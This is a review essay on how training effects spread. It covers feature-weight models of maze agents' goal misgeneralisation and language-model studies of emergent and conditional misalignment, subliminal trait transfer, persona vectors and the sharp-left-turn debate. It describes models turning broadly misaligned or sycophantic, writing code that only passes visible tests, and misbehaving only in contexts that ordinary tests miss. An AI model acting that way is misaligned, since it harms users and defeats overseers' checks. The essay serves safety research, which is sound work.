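Suppose $SS^\top$ is diagonal, with a weight of 3 for every shape and 1 for every colour, and the agent trains on a red cross. The denominator is $3+1=4$. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 3/4 of the trained value. A red diamond shares only the colour, so it gets 1/4. A blue diamond shares neither and gets nothing. With the fitted $\tau$, an agent choosing between the blue cross and the red diamond would reach the cross 55% of the time, the diamond 27% and neither 19%.

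The same weights reproduce the effects of a second training stage. In the next table, the trained value is 1 and an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

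After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.25 because it is red. The second stage adds the missing 0.75, split 3 to 1 between cross and red. The cross therefore ends up with 0.56 instead of 0.75, while red rises to 0.44. The diamond keeps its 0.75 because the second stage included no diamonds.

The agent now values a red diamond at 1.19 and a red cross at 1, so it would prefer its old goal to the one it trained on most recently. Every reward in the second stage was correct, and the agent pursues the red cross as well as training required. The preference would show only in a maze with both objects.

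A blue diamond and a red cross share no features, so training an agent on one adds nothing to the value it assigns to the other. The agent learns both goals in full, whichever comes first, which matches the absence of strong order effects for such goals.

A distractor changes what the agent learns, because simulated training also lowers the value of the distractor's features. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond and all values start at zero. The value of diamond falls, and red gains less because both objects are red. In the first step, cross gains six times as much value as red, compared with three times without the distractor. Adding the distractor separates the two features in the training data, which is a familiar remedy, and the model predicts how much it helps.

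The fitted $SS^\top$ is less regular than the example. Its shape weights are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 each for plus and ring, and 3.5 for diamond. Its colour weights are 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. The four trained shapes average 6.2 and the three trained colours 3.6, so shape outweighs colour by less than 3 to 1. Red outweighs diamond, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agent that preferred red objects after training on a red diamond. The matrix also shows what Brown and Young call *feature confusion*. For example, training on a diamond raises the value of circles, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

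### Comparison with Shepard's law

Like Shepard's law, this model predicts that an agent responds more strongly to objects that resemble the one it was trained on. But similarity here is a weighted count of shared features, so the value does not fall exponentially with distance.

In the example with weights of 3 and 1, we define an object's distance from the trained goal as the total weight of the goal's features that the object lacks. The table compares the model with an exponential with the same first step. The last column gives the model's probability that the agent reaches the object when no other object is in the maze.

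| Object | Distance | Share of trained value | Exponential | Probability of reaching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0 | 1 | 1 | 81% |
| Blue cross | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Red diamond | 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 59% |
| Blue diamond | 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 50% |

The value falls linearly with distance. The probability falls faster as the distance grows, whereas Shepard's curve starts steep and flattens. The odds of reaching the object do fall exponentially, by about 30% for each unit of distance, but this follows from the preference function that Brown and Young assumed, so it isn't evidence that agents follow Shepard's law.

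Generalisation in the model also depends on direction. With the fitted matrix and a start from zero, an agent trained on a red cross gives a red diamond 29% of the trained value, while one trained on a red diamond gives a red cross 42%. The percentages differ because red makes up a larger part of the red diamond's total weight than of the red cross's. Shepard averaged the two directions, which removes this difference. Values in the model can also become negative, as they can for rings after training on a cross, whereas an exponential never falls below zero.

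Brown and Young fitted the weights to agents' behaviour, so the circularity objection applies unless the model also predicts the choices of agents left out of the fitting.

### Predictions for new training histories

Brown and Young measured prediction error as the KL divergence between observed and predicted choices, where zero means a perfect prediction. They tested the model on held-out data in three ways. First, they left out a random quarter of the training histories at a time. Second, they fitted the model to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents. Third, they fitted it to cases without distractors and tested it on cases with them.

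| Model | Random quarter held out | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
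| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model did best in every test. Its success on two-stage agents is the strongest result, because no agent in the data used to fit it had an earlier goal to retain. The model predicted persistence and blocking from how agents generalised after a single stage. Its error was still about half that of predicting equal probabilities, so much remained unexplained.

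Training history clearly matters, since a model that uses only the last training stage did much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker. On the random held-out quarters, ignoring order raised the error by only 0.002, less than the standard error of about 0.003. In the test on two-stage agents, it raised the error by 0.017. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture its effects.

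The results also cast some doubt on the assumption that feature values add up. The model with pairs of features lets a red cross be worth more or less than the sum of red and cross. Its error was 0.164, compared with 0.179 for the other model that left out confusion between features. It did worse than the full model, but that comparison is less fair because the full model includes this confusion.

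Brown and Young's lower limits on the error support the same conclusion. To find how well any model of this type could do, they fitted values directly to each agent's own choices. A separate value for every object gave an error of 0.092, and a value for every feature gave 0.125, so the agents' preferences are not quite additive. On the same data, the full model had an error of 0.151, which is 89% of the way from the error with equal probabilities to the 0.125 limit for additive values. This is impressive because the model used 57 numbers shared across all agents, while the limit used ten for each agent.

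The model, fitted to all the data, predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when the comparison excluded the outcome of reaching neither object. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from predicting how often agents reach any object.

### Chance, context and new features

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already found that the difference can be large. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

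Most of the first 100 agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as the original agent had, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Yellow combines the image's red and green channels, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel went to the green line, while those that had used the red channel went to the gem. An apparent preference for shape could therefore be an arbitrary choice of colour channel. On a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line.

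In a later test with 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A model that makes one prediction per training history cannot anticipate such an agent. Brown and Young reply that their experiment contains many histories that differ only by swapping one colour or shape for another, and that these serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. These histories should make the average feature weights more reliable, but they don't measure how much chance affects any single agent. Training several agents on each history would show how much of the remaining error is unpredictable.

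The weights also seem to depend on the network and the images. Agents usually followed colour in the yellow-line maze but shape in Brown and Young's. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the original images made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since most agents still chose the gem over the red line in the simplified maze, where both were always visible. Brown and Young attribute their result to a bias towards shape in convolutional networks. They tested one architecture and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, so developers would have to fit the matrix again for a different system.

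Even in the same mazes, the matrix has no entry for a new feature such as yellow. Agents never trained on green objects, circles or hollow diamonds, but the fitting data included the agents' choices about these objects. The held-out tests therefore covered new training histories but no new features.

A model that gives each object a fixed value also leaves out the effect of the surroundings. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending on the layout. Brown and Young averaged over random mazes, so their model predicts how often an agent will choose an object but not in which mazes. Dorn and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise found that agents pursued a mixture of goals in a simple environment. They described the agents' choice of goal as "often inexplicable" and suspected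 that it depended on subtle features of the environment.

*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda that Young lists among his posts, proposes modelling how motivations and goals change throughout training, because several different motives can produce the same behaviour at any one time. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, applies a related idea to language models. It is looking for ways to align a model before reinforcement learning so that the alignment survives the later training. Early goals persisted in mazes, which is somewhat encouraging, but the same effect could preserve a bad goal. Developers of large language models also cannot list every relevant feature in advance or train hundreds of models to find the weights, as Brown and Young could with their objects and small agents.

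## How far training effects spread in language models

Brown and Young could describe every object in their mazes by its colour and shape. Nobody can list the features of a conversation that way, but researchers can train a language model on one kind of text and test it on tasks that resemble that text less and less.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examined how far the effects of training on stories about AI spread. Korbak and colleagues started with a model pretrained on general text, about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI has a chance to misbehave but acts well, trained a second on 230,000 documents in which it misbehaves, and gave a third neither set. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the final training. All three copies then went through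 the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question-answering, with no safety training, and ended up with about the same general ability.

| Test of alignment | Difference between the three copies |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions about scenarios in the documents | Clear, in the expected order |
| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Same order, but smaller |
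| Seven tests of chat behaviour | The two midtrained copies were about equal on five, and each did better on one |
| Tests in which the model acts as an agent | None on average |

This looks like the fading that a similarity-decay law predicts, and it affects the model's pursuit of the intended goal rather than its skill. But the researchers ranked the tests by type of task and did not measure their distance from the documents, so the results can't show how quickly the effect fades with distance.

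Some of the fading may be due to later training rather than distance from the training data. OpenAI found that the harm from the misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, and that scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during the same stage.

The documents did have some effect on chat behaviour. Both midtrained copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, even though one of them had trained on stories of AI misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that the documents made alignment a more salient topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

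### The experiment behind the documents

The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Geodesic Research. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. Some scenarios were based on articles and others on textbooks, and the researchers had generated documents to match only the article-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

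| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A single length scale cannot fit the effects of both the misaligned and the aligned documents. The shift from article to textbook questions is the same in every row, yet the small effect of the misaligned documents vanished while the large effect of the aligned ones did not fade.

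The benefit also lasted through further training, as the effects of early training did in the mazes. After instruction and safety training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the researchers tested this persistence on the article questions, which are the most similar to the documents.

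Several differences could explain why OpenAI saw less benefit. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents, most of them during pretraining, while OpenAI added about 340 million, all during midtraining. OpenAI's model also went through reasoning training and reasoned before answering. Korbak and colleagues call their results preliminary and list the amount and timing of the data as things to vary.

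### Narrow training with broad effects

In other experiments, training effects spread to unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. They named this *emergent misalignment*.

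*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls for the insecure-code experiments. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Nor did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second control is awkward for a law based on distance, because the answers in the two datasets were identical and so were their distances to any new answer. Whether the effect spread depended on the request, which changed what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

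The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, even though the distance between code and the test sentences never changed. The last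 checkpoint before misalignment appeared had on average 93% of the coding behaviour.

Other researchers have induced the effect in much smaller models with bad medical or financial advice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. The rapid recovery reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

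The form of the text may explain part of the contrast with midtraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for material related to the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. Training on text about bad behaviour teaches a model what such text looks like, whereas training on bad responses adjusts the model to produce them itself.

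### Task, topic and trait

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, came closest to measuring a generalisation gradient for misalignment. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make twelve datasets. They fine-tuned a model on harmful responses from one dataset, then tested it on all twelve.

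Changing the task usually reduced the spread more than changing the topic. When tutoring in another subject, a model trained on harmful tutoring was much more misaligned than one trained on harmful critiques. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can include instructions to the user.

Natural tasks do not come with a scale of similarity, so the researchers also built an artificial language in which they could set the similarity of topics and tasks separately. Each task had two coherent kinds of answer, one of which they labelled "misaligned", although neither was harmful. They trained a small network to give the first kind everywhere, then retrained it to give the second kind for a single combination of topic and task. The second kind spread more to topics and tasks that were more similar, and task similarity again had the stronger effect. This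 supports a decay law, since the researchers fixed the similarities before they saw the results. But the law needs at least two length scales, one for topic and one for task, because a single distance that weighted them equally would misjudge how far the behaviour spreads.

When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on good responses from one cell, misalignment on a broad set of prompts usually fell to almost zero, whichever task they used. Repair therefore did not follow the same gradient as the spread of misalignment. If distance affected both equally, good responses from a distant task should have helped much less than those from the original one.

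How far a training effect spreads also depends on the trait being trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. Models that learned to flatter in legal or medical conversations did so almost as often in conversations about finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice usually carried over less fully to other topics.

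Mukherjee and colleagues found that they could predict the rate in a new domain without any distance. They adapted the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues to rates of behaviour. If $p$ is the rate of the behaviour in the trained domain and $p'$ the rate in another, then approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p')=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, with $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% in the trained domain correspond to 31%, 50% and about 70% in the other domain.

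For each of 14 pairs of domains, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variance. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth less accurately, explaining a median of 94% of the variance for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice. In one pair of domains, one model's slope was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large weights moved a model along its line, so these choices reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour in the trained domain too. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers. The domains were equally far apart in both cases, so the length scale, if there is one, depends on which layers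 training updates.

A developer still has to fit a separate line for each pair of domains, using misbehaviour collected from earlier models in the new domain. This record of past failures is used in place of a measure of distance between the domains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the clearest case where similarity of content fails to predict how far training effects spread. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often, although lists of three-digit numbers have almost no content in common with questions about animals.

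Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the network's weights and training a small addition to them. Its *rank* sets how many independent directions the addition can use. In the open models they tested, the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

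The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on the numbers, the student mentioned them in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in training, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under a different one. The trait spread to content very different from the training data, but mostly did not persist after a small change to the system prompt.

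The effect may not be an artifact in every case. The original study also found it in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment, and not just animal preferences, can pass to a student through harmless prompts. This happened even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only its probability for each word. That method was more effective than training on text the teacher had written. However, they also used LoRA.

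When students learned from the same misaligned teacher, their training data affected how much misalignment they picked up, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks were most affected. The students were most misaligned on the tasks closest to the teacher's own harmful training data. They had never seen that data, so distance from their own training data could not have predicted where they would be most misaligned.

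Betley and colleagues found another case of training effects spreading far beyond the training examples, which they called *weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format, whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. When a new question had that format, the model answered in keeping with Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but it behaved normally otherwise. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The training answers are individually innocuous but together identify a person, a connection that would be missed by measuring distance from each training example separately.

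### Near in another space

A defender of the law can say that these effects spread only between texts that are close in the right space. Two texts with unrelated content may still depend on the same parameters, in which case the neural tangent kernel between them is large and training on one changes the model's behaviour on the other. This is plausible for subliminal learning, because the student usually starts from the same weights as its teacher. The defence is useful only if researchers can identify the space before they see the effects.

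Persona vectors are the best-known attempt to predict how far training effects spread. A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or malice. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues, who created persona vectors, reported in 2025 that the distance a model moved along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it expressed the trait afterwards. They also proposed projecting the training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

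Projecting an activation onto a direction measures how far it extends in that direction. If the vector for malice is $(0.6, 0.8)$, an activation of $(5,0)$ scores 3 and one of $(0,5)$ scores 4. Training on a dataset whose responses score well above the model's usual ones should push the model towards the trait, whatever the responses are about. For example, Chen and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions increased a model's tendency towards malice. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will cause a trait, and combines them with gradients to identify such data more accurately.

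Only the forecast avoids the circularity objection, because the correlation with movement during fine-tuning can be measured only after the model has changed. Even the forecast is limited to traits for which someone has found a vector.

The link between a direction and behaviour also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, on secure and insecure code. Training on insecure code with LoRA moved the model towards a misalignment direction. Training all the weights moved it slightly away from that direction, by about the same amount for both kinds of code. Rao and colleagues likewise found that signatures reported in earlier work did not consistently track misaligned behaviour during training.

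Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a distance measured before fine-tuning. They taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' mistakes and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained two open models on each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned versions. They then measured each version's *narrowness*, or how much more often it showed the behaviour under its own training prompt than under others.

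The distance measure compares the network's average activations under the training prompt with those under its default prompt. A larger distance correlated with a narrower spread of training effects, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variance.

The researchers also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained it to agree with users' mistakes under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. A comparison run that barely changed the distance still reduced narrowness to 16.9, so the extra training probably explains some of the effect.

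This distance is between the training context and a default that the model uses nearly everywhere. It has little to do with how far a training case is from a test case, since two very different contexts can both be close to the default. On Zhao and colleagues' account, training near the default changes something that all contexts share, so the behaviour can spread to very different contexts at once.

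*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that a model's initial state matters. The model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also tended to shift more similarly. This overlap is a kind of similarity, so some form of the law may hold for a model's activations even when it fails for the text.

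### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar contexts

Developers often mix harmful examples with harmless ones, by accident or to dilute the harm. Dubiński and colleagues found that this mixing can confine emergent misalignment to contexts that resemble the harmful examples, so ordinary tests will not detect it. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked each model the same general questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction that made the format resemble the coding data.

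| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | Format resembling the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The questions in the two columns ask for the same things, so the difference comes from the context. A loss of skill does not explain it, since in a related experiment with harmful recipes, a model that misbehaved only in related contexts was as accurate as the original model on a test of common misconceptions.

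Conditional misalignment resembles a decay law in that misbehaviour is concentrated near the bad examples. The harmless examples help to produce a sharp drop, as the unrewarded stimulus did in Shepard and Kannappan's network. Because the drop follows the boundary between the bad and harmless examples, its width depends on the mixture and is weak evidence of a general length scale. For some individual questions, misalignment rose and then fell as the share of insecure code grew.

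Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions resembled the insecure code training, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The teaching control from the original study caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts resembled its training, but GPT-4o rarely did.

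Another countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during fine-tuning that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model need not learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that this reduced misalignment when the instruction was absent, but that the misalignment could return when a new instruction had a similar form, and in some models even when it had the opposite meaning. Two such opposite instructions would be close under a distance based on wording but far apart under one based on meaning. Training a model on its own responses, or including reasoning in the training data, generally reduced the misalignment that new instructions triggered but did not eliminate it.

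A low rate of misalignment on standard questions therefore gives developers limited assurance, because those questions may not resemble the harmful training data. GENIES found large failures after small changes to an instruction, and in conditional misalignment the relevant change may be a detail of format. To find such failures, developers would need to test prompts similar to any harmful examples in their data, which they may not know about.

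### Whether goals or skills carry further

Researchers disagree about whether a system's skills or its intended goals generalise further. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn" in which systems begin to work well in domains far beyond their training and can reshape the world as humans do. He expects their alignment to fail to generalise along with their capabilities.

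The argument that capabilities generalise further than goals starts from a difference in feedback. Good reasoning and planning help with nearly every task, so training rewards them nearly everywhere. A system that reasons badly in a new domain also gets bad results, which give it a reason to correct itself. A system that competently pursues a proxy goal succeeds by that proxy's measure, so it gets no comparable signal that the goal is wrong. Human evolution is the most popular precedent. Natural selection shaped both our abilities and our motives around reproduction in ancestral conditions. Our abilities have since proved useful far outside those conditions, even taking people to the Moon, but our motives now lead to reproduction less reliably because many people use contraception.

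The opposite view is that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Language models are trained on so much human discussion of what is good and bad that they may acquire a broad understanding of values before they can act effectively over long periods. Children similarly know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models can work well as small additions to a pretrained network, which suggests that the network already represents much of what they need. A cautious system can also treat unfamiliar outcomes as bad by default, but no default that simple will make it competent.

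This argument is strong on whether a model understands values but weaker on whether it acts on them. The maze agent, for instance, represented the cheese but often walked away from it. Defenders of the opposite view also accept that a powerful policy could exploit a reward model's errors.

Some of the language-model results favour the optimists. Training on documents about aligned AI improved answers to questions that had no matching documents, and training on good responses from one task repaired behaviour on others. Good conduct can evidently spread a long way from little data. Other results favour Soares. A narrow change in training can alter a model's conduct while leaving it fluent and capable. In OpenAI's experiment, the three copies had equal skills, but the benefit of the aligned documents faded before reaching agentic tasks.

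Neither set of results settles the matter, because they compare skills learned from vast pretraining with conduct adjusted using a small amount of extra text. Emergent misalignment also starts from bad examples, so it is not goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward. It shows that a bad trait can spread beyond the behaviour in its training data, which is consistent with good traits spreading equally well.

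A fair test would measure skill and conduct on the same cases at several distances from training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what such a test would need. Its benchmark tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and separately measures capability, coherence and refusals, so that a model that is only incoherent does not count as misaligned. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways. Plotting alignment as a single curve could therefore hide differences in how each kind of misbehaviour changes with distance from training.

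The two sides also have different systems in mind. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, reconciles them partly by their different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervise it, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Current experiments mostly use short exchanges that a judge can check, which are closer to the optimists' assumptions than to Soares's.

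*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that generalisation depends on both the distance and the direction of a new case from the training data. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines may recognise one with four, but may fail on one with two or six, even if the fork is otherwise familiar. The essay counts training a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well among the most distant cases. It proposes training directly on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, across many contexts. It gives no data on how well this works, and warns that the training could backfire if a capable system concluded that what it had learned about its own goals was false.
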